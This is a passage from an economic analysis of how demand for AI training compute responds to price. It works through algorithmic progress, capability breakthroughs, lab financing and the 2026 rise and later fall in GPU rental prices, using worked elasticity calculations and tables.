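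Measuring the best models instead of the largest changes the estimate just as much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the naive elasticity is at most 1.1 for the best models, compared with 4.0 for the largest.

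### Did the elasticity itself change?

Errors and changing definitions could explain why estimates for neighbouring periods range from about 4 to 6, and could also lower the estimate for the latest era. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated training compute, but not by how much or when the error arose. If a threefold error built up entirely in the two years after mid-2024, true growth was 2.9-fold a year and the naive elasticity was 1.5, not 2.3. But if bad data were the main cause of the instability, holding the sample and definitions constant would mostly remove it. It remains in the chip sales, where the same method gives 33 and then 1.9.

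Compute grew rapidly in 2023 and 2024 while its price was nearly constant. No change in elasticity can explain this, because buyers' responsiveness to price affects growth only when the price changes. A higher elasticity could in principle explain the jump around 2010, but the elasticity would have had to rise from 1.1 to 4.9 within a few years.

Shifts in demand fit the record much better. They can explain why growth has changed pace while prices fell steadily, and why buyers facing the same prices have increased their compute at very different rates. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, compared with 4.1-fold for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Chip prices don't explain this gap, because language-model developers had no special chips that got cheaper much faster than everyone else's. They started small and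 caught up with the frontier around 2020, after which growth in the ten largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year.

A constant elasticity of 1 fits every row of the era table if demand at a constant price grew about 5% a year before 2010, 3.5-fold from 2010 to 2017, 3-fold from 2018 to 2022, 4.7-fold in 2023 and early 2024, and 2.5-fold since. These growth rates seem plausible, but an elasticity of 0.5 would fit just as well if they were somewhat higher.

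A constant elasticity much above 2 is harder to defend. In the latest era, an elasticity above 2.3 would mean that developers would have wanted less compute each year at a constant price. The upper limit for the era before 2010 is even lower, at 1.1, but university researchers with small grants probably responded to prices differently from today's labs.

The true elasticity may still have changed gradually while demand shifted a lot. One argument is that it falls as training takes up more of a company's resources. Suppose a company has $10 billion to spend and would double its training budget whenever the price of compute halved, an elasticity of 2. If it spends $100 million on training, it can double that to $200 million. If it already spends $8 billion, it can only raise that to $10 billion, so its compute rises 2.5-fold and its elasticity is about 1.3. Once training takes the whole $10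 billion, the elasticity is 1 because spending can't rise any further.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested such budget limits as one reason growth in the largest models slowed after 2016, and spending is now far higher. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and that the industry's investment in chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If frontier labs used most of the world's AI compute, that investment would have to more than double every year to sustain 4-fold growth.

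The opposing argument is that cheaper compute creates new uses, and the revenue from them keeps the budget from binding. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running AI models on standard tests stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. This finding is about using models, not training them, but revenue from use pays for training. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast may be able to triple its spending on compute without devoting a larger share of its resources to training.

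New uses don't always raise training compute, at least at first. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. New reasoning techniques then made post-training much more productive. As Epoch AI explains, this let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still get a better model on many tasks. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Looking only at the final training runs would therefore give the false impression that OpenAI bought less compute as it got cheaper.

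The share argument seems right that the elasticity falls once a company nears the limit of what it can raise, but on its own it implies a fall only to 1. Before that limit, a larger share can raise the elasticity, because a cut in the price of compute saves more money when compute is most of a model's cost. There is no sign yet that the largest labs have reached the limit. Their spending on compute was still growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year in late 2026, although hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% in the first months of that year.

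## Capability breakthroughs and algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer buys four units of compute at $100 million each and would buy eight at $50 million, an elasticity of 1. Then researchers discover that large models can do something new, and the developer now wants three times as much compute at any price, or 12 units at $100 million and 24 at $50 million. If the price halves in the same year, the developer's purchases rise sixfold, from four units to 24. An analyst who attributes the whole increase to the lower price would calculate an elasticity of 2.6, even though the lower price only doubled purchases and the discovery tripled them.

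A breakthrough like this is a demand shift, so it inflates the estimated elasticity when it coincides with a falling price.

### Three breakthroughs and what followed

In autumn 2012, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Three researchers in Toronto had trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. Five years later, DeepMind spent about $600,000 training AlphaGo Zero. The price of compute fell roughly fivefold over that period, so with an elasticity of 2 and no shift in demand, spending would have risen only fivefold, to $5,000. The comparison is crude because AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive for its time, but no plausible elasticity could explain such a large increase without a shift in demand.

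In early 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which gave developers a reason to expect that a much bigger model would be worth the money. GPT-3, released that May, cost about $2 million to train, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT's popularity can't explain GPT-4's budget. The 2023 surge in chip sales, which Epoch AI recorded while prices hardly fell, was probably due in large part to ChatGPT's popularity.

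OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025. But the cheaper Blackwell chips reached buyers within a few months of the first reasoning models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the breakthrough from that of the lower price.

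At an elasticity of 2, spending grows by the same factor as the price falls. Any faster growth must come from a demand shift, which the last column shows:

| Period | Spending compared | Growth in spending per year | Yearly fall in price (factor) | Demand shift per year at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to October 2017 | AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero | 3.6-fold | 1.38 | 2.6-fold |
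| May 2020 to March 2023 | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 2.9-fold | 1.54 | 1.9-fold |
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | All AI chip sales | 4.8-fold | 1.05 | 4.6-fold |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | All AI chip sales | 1.7-fold | 1.8 | None |

In the last period, an elasticity of about 2 could account for all the growth in chip sales, but only if reasoning models added nothing to demand. If reasoning models raised demand by 30% a year, the elasticity was 1.4. Many of those chips went to running reasoning models, which use far more compute per answer, so a correct estimate for chip sales might still be wrong for training.

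A breakthrough can also change the elasticity itself. In Narayanan and Pace's model of AI services, better AI substitutes more easily for human work, which makes demand for AI more sensitive to price. If AI costs two-thirds as much as human work, their formulas give a price elasticity of about 0.7 when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 1.4 when it is 2. Demand for training compute may also become more sensitive to price if developers expect to sell their models as replacements for labour.

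### When cheaper compute causes the breakthrough

Removing the whole effect of breakthroughs from the estimate would be a mistake, because cheaper compute helped produce them. The Toronto researchers could afford to train AlexNet because gaming cards had become cheap and fast. At 2012 prices, training GPT-3 would have cost more than $20 million instead of $2 million. OpenAI might still have trained it, but probably later.

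In a causal diagram of this problem, the price of compute directly affects how much compute developers want. It also affects breakthroughs, since cheap compute allows more and larger experiments, and breakthroughs in turn affect how much compute developers want. Other causes, such as talented researchers and eager investors, affect both breakthroughs and the amount of compute developers want.

The direct elasticity measures only the arrow from the price to compute. The total effect also includes the path through breakthroughs. Suppose the direct elasticity is 1, so that at a constant price demand grew 3.5-fold a year, and suppose breakthroughs account for a doubling each year and other causes for the remaining 1.75-fold. The total effect then depends on how many breakthroughs would have happened without cheaper chips:

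- If all of them would have happened anyway, the total elasticity is also 1.
- If they would have added only 1.4-fold a year to demand instead of 2-fold, it is about 2.
- If none would have happened, it is 2.9.

Breakthroughs and new uses of AI take time, so forecasts should use the direct elasticity for next year and the total effect for a fifteen-year horizon.

A regression that controls for breakthroughs, for example with a variable that switches on after ChatGPT's release, leaves out the effect that price has on demand through breakthroughs, so it can't estimate the total effect of price. It can also distort the estimate of the direct elasticity. If a breakthrough happened while compute was still expensive, researchers were probably unusually good or investors unusually generous, and either would raise demand for compute anyway. Among periods with similar breakthroughs, high prices would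 therefore tend to coincide with strong demand, and developers would look less sensitive to price than they are.

Researchers disagree about how much breakthroughs depend on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest algorithmic advances historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. But in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated that half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible even if every project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. These findings are compatible if most innovations need little compute but the most valuable ones need a lot. In that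 case, cheap compute matters more for breakthroughs than Barnett's count suggests.

### Better algorithms as a price cut

Most algorithmic progress is incremental. Each year, developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so it includes these gains. If efficiency doubles, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve what previously took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

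Suppose developers care about effective compute, because that determines how good their models are. If the price of physical compute falls at rate d and efficiency grows at rate e, both in logarithms, the price of effective compute falls at d + e. Demand for effective compute then grows at a + ε(d + e), where a is now the growth in demand at a constant price of effective compute. Physical compute is effective compute divided by efficiency, so its growth rate is lower by e:

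$$g=a+\varepsilon(d+e)-e=a+\varepsilon d+(\varepsilon-1)e$$

Better algorithms cause the same kind of rebound as more efficient chips. Each unit of effective compute needs less physical compute and therefore costs less, so developers want more of it. If efficiency doubles, they need about 30% less physical compute at an elasticity of 0.5, the same amount at 1, and twice as much at 2. Algorithmic progress therefore raises demand for physical compute only if the elasticity is above 1.

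This question became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading models using about a tenth of the training compute that comparable models needed. Many commentators predicted that demand for AI chips would fall, but Epoch AI argued that it would rise, partly because spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. That growth shows that total spending doesn't have to fall when algorithms improve, but the improvements may not have caused it, because a large enough shift in demand would have raised spending even if ε were below one.

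Solving for the elasticity gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{g-a+e}{d+e}=1+\frac{s-a}{d+e}$$

where s is the growth rate of spending. With 5-fold growth in compute, 3.5-fold growth in spending, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency and no other demand shift, the elasticity is

$$\frac{1.61+1.79}{0.36+1.79}\approx 1.6$$

The estimated elasticity was 4.5 without algorithmic progress. Including that progress lowers the estimate because effective compute grew 30-fold a year while its price fell by a factor of 8.6, so the same growth in spending reflects a response to a much larger fall in price.

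Like the naive elasticity, 1.6 is an upper limit unless demand would otherwise have shrunk. The dividing line between elastic and inelastic demand is still 3.5-fold yearly growth at a constant price, so accounting for algorithmic progress only moves the estimate closer to 1. If demand would have grown 3-fold a year, the elasticity is 1.07 instead of 1.4, and if it would have grown 4-fold, it is 0.94 instead of 0.6. With algorithmic progress included, an elasticity as low as 0.5 would require demand for effective compute to have grown tenfold a year at a constant price.

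This calculation must count each effect of a breakthrough only once. If reasoning models let developers reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, that saving belongs in e as a price cut. If they also made a given capability more valuable, that increase belongs in a. Putting the whole effect in both would make the estimated elasticity too low.

### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, they examined three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained with the same recipe. Capability rose by about 0.168 points for each unit of log compute.

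Ho and colleagues then estimated that frontier capability would have grown by 0.297 points a year if training compute had stayed the same. Dividing this by 0.168, the capability gain per unit of log compute, gives 1.77 in natural logarithms, or about a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year. The result depends heavily on the model family used to estimate the 0.168. LLaMA 2 gives fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the 95% intervals run from no progress to 50-fold. When they instead followed the models with the most efficient algorithms, the central estimate was ninefold.

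Other estimates of the yearly gain differ by more than a factor of ten. An influential 2024 analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold gain, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found about 3.5-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) got 2.1-fold by adding up the effects of individual innovations. Anson Ho's personal best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold.

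| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied elasticity, no other demand shift |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | None | 4.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.1 |
| 2024 analysis | 3-fold | 1.9 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 1.5 |
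| Anson Ho's personal best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.5 (2.2 to 1.3) |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.4 to 1.3 |

The implied elasticity varies much less than the estimates of algorithmic progress. Even a twofold yearly gain cuts the elasticity from 4.5 to 2.2, but raising the gain from sixfold to 60-fold lowers it only from 1.6 to 1.3.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too high for this purpose. A comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match them with far less compute even if the best algorithms had improved only modestly.

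*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which questions the usual estimates, provides a check that doesn't require separating hardware gains from algorithmic ones. It reports that nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. Over the roughly seven years between the two models, the price of GPT-2's level of capability therefore fell by an average factor of 2.5 a year, from hardware and software together. This implies an elasticity of 2.4. But the comparison measures progress on a very small model, and frontier developers may have gained more.

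Errors in compute estimates matter less here than they did for the naive elasticity. If outsiders overestimated how fast training compute grew, they also underestimated algorithmic progress, because the two together have to account for the same improvement in capability. Suppose the overestimate built up to threefold over six years. Compute then grew 4.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grew 7.2-fold instead of 6-fold. The implied elasticity stays at 1.6 if the spending figures are right, and falls to 1.5 if they contain the same error.

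Algorithmic progress may also not proceed at a constant yearly rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that, across 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, error in predicting a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. Larger training runs, better algorithms and more suitable training data could each explain part of this. If algorithms explain much of it, a rate measured before 2026 understates how fast effective compute is getting cheaper now.

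### Which gains lower the price at the frontier

All these calculations assume that better algorithms help a developer train the next frontier model as much as they help others catch up with the last one. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is an exception because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but not to develop new ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first.

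Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their calculation, but developers don't always disclose distillation, and training on text written by a larger model has a similar effect. If only half of the sixfold annual gain, measured on a log scale, applies at the frontier, efficiency there grows 2.4-fold a year and the implied elasticity is 2.0.

Some algorithmic progress costs money. Anson Ho thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If a developer halves the compute a model needs by paying for better data, the price of effective compute falls by less than half.

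### Gains that depend on scale

A deeper objection is that algorithmic progress can't be cleanly separated from compute, because some algorithms become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with different algorithms. Most of the recent innovations gave about the same gain at every size, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use, grew with scale. By Anson Ho's reading of their results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

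Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all against ordinary Transformers, because the design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size.

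Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, measured in logarithms, came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. For a developer that already trains Transformers, a larger advantage over LSTMs doesn't make the next model cheaper. If only the remaining 12% works like a price cut, efficiency grew just 1.09-fold a year and the implied elasticity goes back up to 3.8.

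That probably understates the role of algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to runs about a hundred thousand times larger. They left out reasoning and ran no experiments on better data. Most of the 2026 Claude models used so little compute that scale can't explain much of the most recent progress. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

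Compute and algorithms are also linked through research, since developers use compute to find and test new algorithms. Suppose 1% more compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by θ percent. A fall in the price of chips then has a further effect: developers buy more compute, which improves their algorithms, which makes effective compute cheaper still. Including this loop, the elasticity of physical compute is

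$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\varepsilon-1)\theta}$$

provided that (ε − 1)θ is below one. If ε is 1.6 and θ is 0.5, the total is 2.3. If ε is 1, the loop changes nothing, because better algorithms then leave demand for chips as it was. If ε is 0.5, the total is only 0.4, because the algorithms that cheaper chips help developers find let them train with fewer chips.

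## Investor sentiment, finance and scarce supply

Developers have paid for much of frontier training with money from investors, lenders and parent companies. When these funders become more optimistic about AI, demand shifts because developers can buy more compute at any given price. Optimism has mostly grown since 2020 while the price of compute has fallen, so the naive elasticity overstates how much demand responds to price.

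A surge of optimism can also make the naive elasticity too low, or even negative. This happens when suppliers can't keep up and the price rises along with the amount of compute, as it did in 2026.

### Who pays for frontier training

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, so customers covered less than half its costs. By the third quarter of 2026, customers covered almost all of its operating expenses. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion.

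Future compute still depends on what people believe about AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's signed commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors make up the difference.

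Labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, rely on their parent companies for funding. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of these companies together would invest more cash than their operations bring in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings, so outside investors would have more influence over their budgets too.

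Optimism can raise demand by raising what a developer expects a model to be worth. In all the simple value functions derived earlier, the developer's choice of compute depends only on A/P, the ratio of expected value to price. Doubling the expected value therefore has the same effect as halving the price. If expected value grows at rate h and the price falls at rate d, both in logarithms, then

$$g=\varepsilon\,(h+d)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{g}{h+d}$$

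Compute grew 5-fold a year while its price fell by a factor of 1.43 a year. The elasticity is therefore 4.5 if expected value stayed constant, 1.5 if it doubled every year, and 1 if it grew 3.5-fold a year.

Investor optimism can also relax a lab's budget limit. A lab that wants to train a bigger model but can't raise the money will buy twice as much compute when investors double its funding, even if its own expectations haven't changed.

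Frontier labs may not face such a limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan for them when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for early 2026, when lenders arranged much of this debt. But Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The deals are weaker evidence of what lenders would do without such promises, or in a slump.

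### How cheaper finance lowers the price

Part of the apparent effect of investor sentiment on compute demand is a price effect. The user cost of a chip includes interest, so compute gets cheaper when lenders accept a lower rate, even if the chip's purchase price stays the same.

The debt for Anthropic's chips gives a realistic pair of interest rates. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The largest part, $24 billion, has Broadcom's backing and pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no such backing and pays 8.5%. Applying both rates to the earlier example of an H100 with an installed cost of $60,500 gives these hourly costs:

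| Cost per chip-hour | At 5.75% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $2.23 | $2.23 |
| Interest | $0.40 | $0.59 |
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | $2.78 | $2.97 |

Compute costs about 7% more when a developer borrows at 8.5% rather than 5.75%. If its rate fell from 8.5% to 5.75%, the developer would buy 7% more compute at an elasticity of 1 and 14% more at an elasticity of 2. The saving equals about two months of the usual decline in the price of compute, so cheaper debt alone can't explain a boom in which budgets double.

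Interest has such a small effect because chips lose value quickly, so depreciation is most of their cost. It matters more for buildings and power equipment, which lose value more slowly. An asset that loses 5% of its value a year costs its owner 10.75% of that value annually at the lower interest rate and 13.5% at the higher one, an increase of about a quarter.

Lenders also decide how much to lend, which can matter more than the interest rate. In its analysis of the market for AI computing, the consultancy BCG assumes that lenders put up 70% of an investment's value. A company with $3 billion of its own could then buy $10 billion of chips. If lenders cut their share to 50%, the same company could buy only $6 billion.

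That is a 40% drop in purchases. Suppose the debt costs 8.5% and the company's shareholders want a return of 20%. Replacing some of the debt with shareholders' money raises the user cost by only about 5%. Even a careful price series would show only that 5% increase. An analyst who attributed the whole drop in purchases to it would estimate an elasticity of about 10.

Analysts should count interest as part of the price of compute and treat loan limits as a shift in demand. If the user cost already includes interest, also treating low interest rates as a sign of optimism would count the same change twice.

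### When demand outruns supply

As before, let u be a demand shift in logarithms and ψ the elasticity of supply. Setting demand equal to supply gives

$$\Delta\ln P=\frac{u}{\varepsilon+\psi}\qquad\qquad \Delta\ln C=\frac{\psi\,u}{\varepsilon+\psi}$$

Suppose the true elasticity of demand is 1 and developers suddenly want twice as much compute at the old price. The result depends on how readily supply expands:

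| Elasticity of supply | Change in price | Change in compute | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +88% | +7% | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +59% | +26% | −0.5 |
| 2 | +26% | +59% | −2 |

The naive elasticity is −ψ in every row, as it always is when only demand shifts. The first row roughly describes the first few months after a surge, when extra supply can come only from idle chips. Over a few years, as factories and data centres open, conditions become closer to those in the last row.

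In reality, supply grows even at a constant price. Suppose that at a constant price, supply would grow 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024, and demand would grow 3.5-fold. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, the price rises 25% and compute grows 2.8-fold, so the naive elasticity is −4.6.

### Rental prices in 2026

H100 rents fell for nearly two years and then rose. According to BCG, renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses prices from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future rents. In that series, the H100 price fell 41% from its peak in May 2026 and by August had risen 20% from its June low.

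EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from neoclouds, young cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The median of 36 advertised rates at the time was $3.53. The transaction price was 4% above the April figure, and the advertised median was 34% above it.

Newer chips held their price better. Flight puts the rent of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at $6.17 an hour in August, above its May peak. That is about 2.3 times the October transaction price of an H100, and the B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second. The comparison is rough because the months and sources differ, but it suggests that renters paid about the same per operation for either chip. Blackwell chips offer buyers nearly twice the performance per dollar, and in a shortage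 much of that advantage seems to go to the chips' owners rather than to renters.

The indices disagree partly because they measure different things. Advertised prices are what sellers hope to get, and BCG notes that large customers negotiate unpublished discounts. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals and adjusts for unusual prices, while the median of advertised rates weights small and large providers' listings equally. Rents also vary with location and networking, and index providers correct for these differences differently.

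Rental prices also depend on the length of the contract. In mid-July, according to the index provider Silicon Data, renting an H100 immediately cost about 13% more than renting one on a 36-month contract. For a B200, the premium was about 8%. Premiums of this size don't prove there is a shortage, because short-term rents normally exceed long-term ones when people expect chips to become cheaper. But because of the premium, a price series that mixes the two kinds of rental can rise just because more customers are renting at short notice.

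Changes within a single price series are more reliable than differences between series. Silicon Data's H100 index has ranged from 11% below its January 2025 level to about 25% above it. If the low came first, the index then rose by about 40%, close to the 35% rise in BCG's dollar figures between late 2025 and April 2026. The evidence that rents rose by about a third during that winter and spring is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for their level in October is much weaker.

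### How 2026 gives the wrong sign

While rents rose, the labs bought far more compute. You found in November that compute spending was growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Between late 2025 and mid-October 2026, roughly a year, the H100's rent rose from $1.96 to $2.74, or 40%. If the labs had paid those rents, 4-fold growth in spending would mean that Anthropic's compute grew 2.9-fold, and OpenAI's would have grown 2.1-fold. The table also shows the result if the price instead fell at its usual rate:

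| Assumed change in price over the year | Naive elasticity, Anthropic | Naive elasticity, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 40%, like H100 rents | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Falls by a factor of 1.43, the 2020–2026 trend | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The labs probably wanted more compute anyway and helped to push up the price. This is a much more likely explanation of the first row than the literal reading, that they buy more compute because it costs more. If Anthropic's true elasticity is 1, its demand at a constant price grew 4-fold. If it is 2, demand grew 5.6-fold and higher prices prevented half of that growth.

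Neither row uses the right price. Labs get most of their compute by owning chips or signing long contracts, so short-term rents affect only part of their bill. Epoch AI found that most AI compute is outside the frontier labs, so rents depend on many other buyers.

Anthropic's accounts give better evidence because they show what a lab paid. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts third-quarter spending at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Together with the revenue figures, this implies that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.5 billion in the second.

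About $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, though it doesn't say how much more. If the premium was 50% and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, then it bought about 48% more compute in the third quarter at a 20% higher average price, for a naive elasticity of −2.1. A smaller premium would make the figure more negative, because Anthropic would have bought more compute with a smaller rise in price.

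Anthropic accepted this premium in a quarter when it made an operating loss. That suggests its demand is not very sensitive to price over a few months, perhaps because turning customers away or delaying a model would have cost even more. It doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a premium it expected to last, since the company expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open.

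Supply was also growing during the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment of nearly $700 billion a year was not providing enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money went to land, power and buildings for later use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. Some of this growth was probably a response to high prices, and some was probably the result of orders placed long before. An analyst estimating the supply elasticity has to separate the two.

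### Training and customers compete for the same chips

These spending figures also include chips used to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025, or 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026.

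No comparable split is available for the third quarter. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, so much of the expensive short-term compute may have been used to serve customers. The wrong-signed elasticities above therefore describe a lab's total demand for compute, and demand for training compute could have responded differently to price.

Growing use of finished models brings in revenue that pays for more training, but it also makes chips more valuable for serving customers. Suppose a lab uses 70 units of compute for research and 30 for serving customers, and customers suddenly need 45. If the lab can't get more chips quickly, research falls to 55 units, a drop of 21%. If rents rose 40% over the same period, research compute would seem to have an elasticity of 0.7. That estimate is correct only if the value of a chip for serving customers also rose 40%. If that value doubled, the true elasticity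 is about 0.35.

Demand from customers can also weaken while labs are still expanding. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price American businesses paid for AI output fell 41% between March and early September. The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, after raising it by almost half in July. H100 rents still held above their June low, possibly because labs were competing for chips to train on, but the chips' use can't be determined from rents alone.

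How efficiently labs serve customers also affects how many chips are left for training. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. If customers' use grows more slowly than that capacity, labs can move chips to training without buying more, and purchase data would not show the change.

### Signs of a slowdown in autumn 2026

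In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described a week in which investors worried about the data centre buildout and how much debt neoclouds were taking on. Neoclouds typically borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from rent. In September, Roytburg had reported Morgan Stanley's warning that up to $300 billion of bonds behind neoclouds' building plans could be vulnerable if the price of AI output fell. Worried lenders usually charge more or lend less, and the earlier example suggests that lending less reduces purchases more than charging more does. But there is little public evidence that lenders had tightened their terms.

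Rental prices then fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in November that sellers suddenly had more servers than they could find buyers for. A few weeks later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to rent them out to others.

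The price may have fallen because demand fell or because supply caught up with it. Buyers' response to the lower price is evidence about the elasticity only in the second case. Both probably happened. TPU shipments doubled, which points to supply, but startups were subletting their servers, which suggests that at least some buyers wanted less compute than they had planned.

By early December, there was no clear sign that the frontier labs had cut their training plans. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite investors' worries. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate. The startups subletting servers are weak evidence about the labs,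 because smaller companies have less money and more reason to give up on training their own models.

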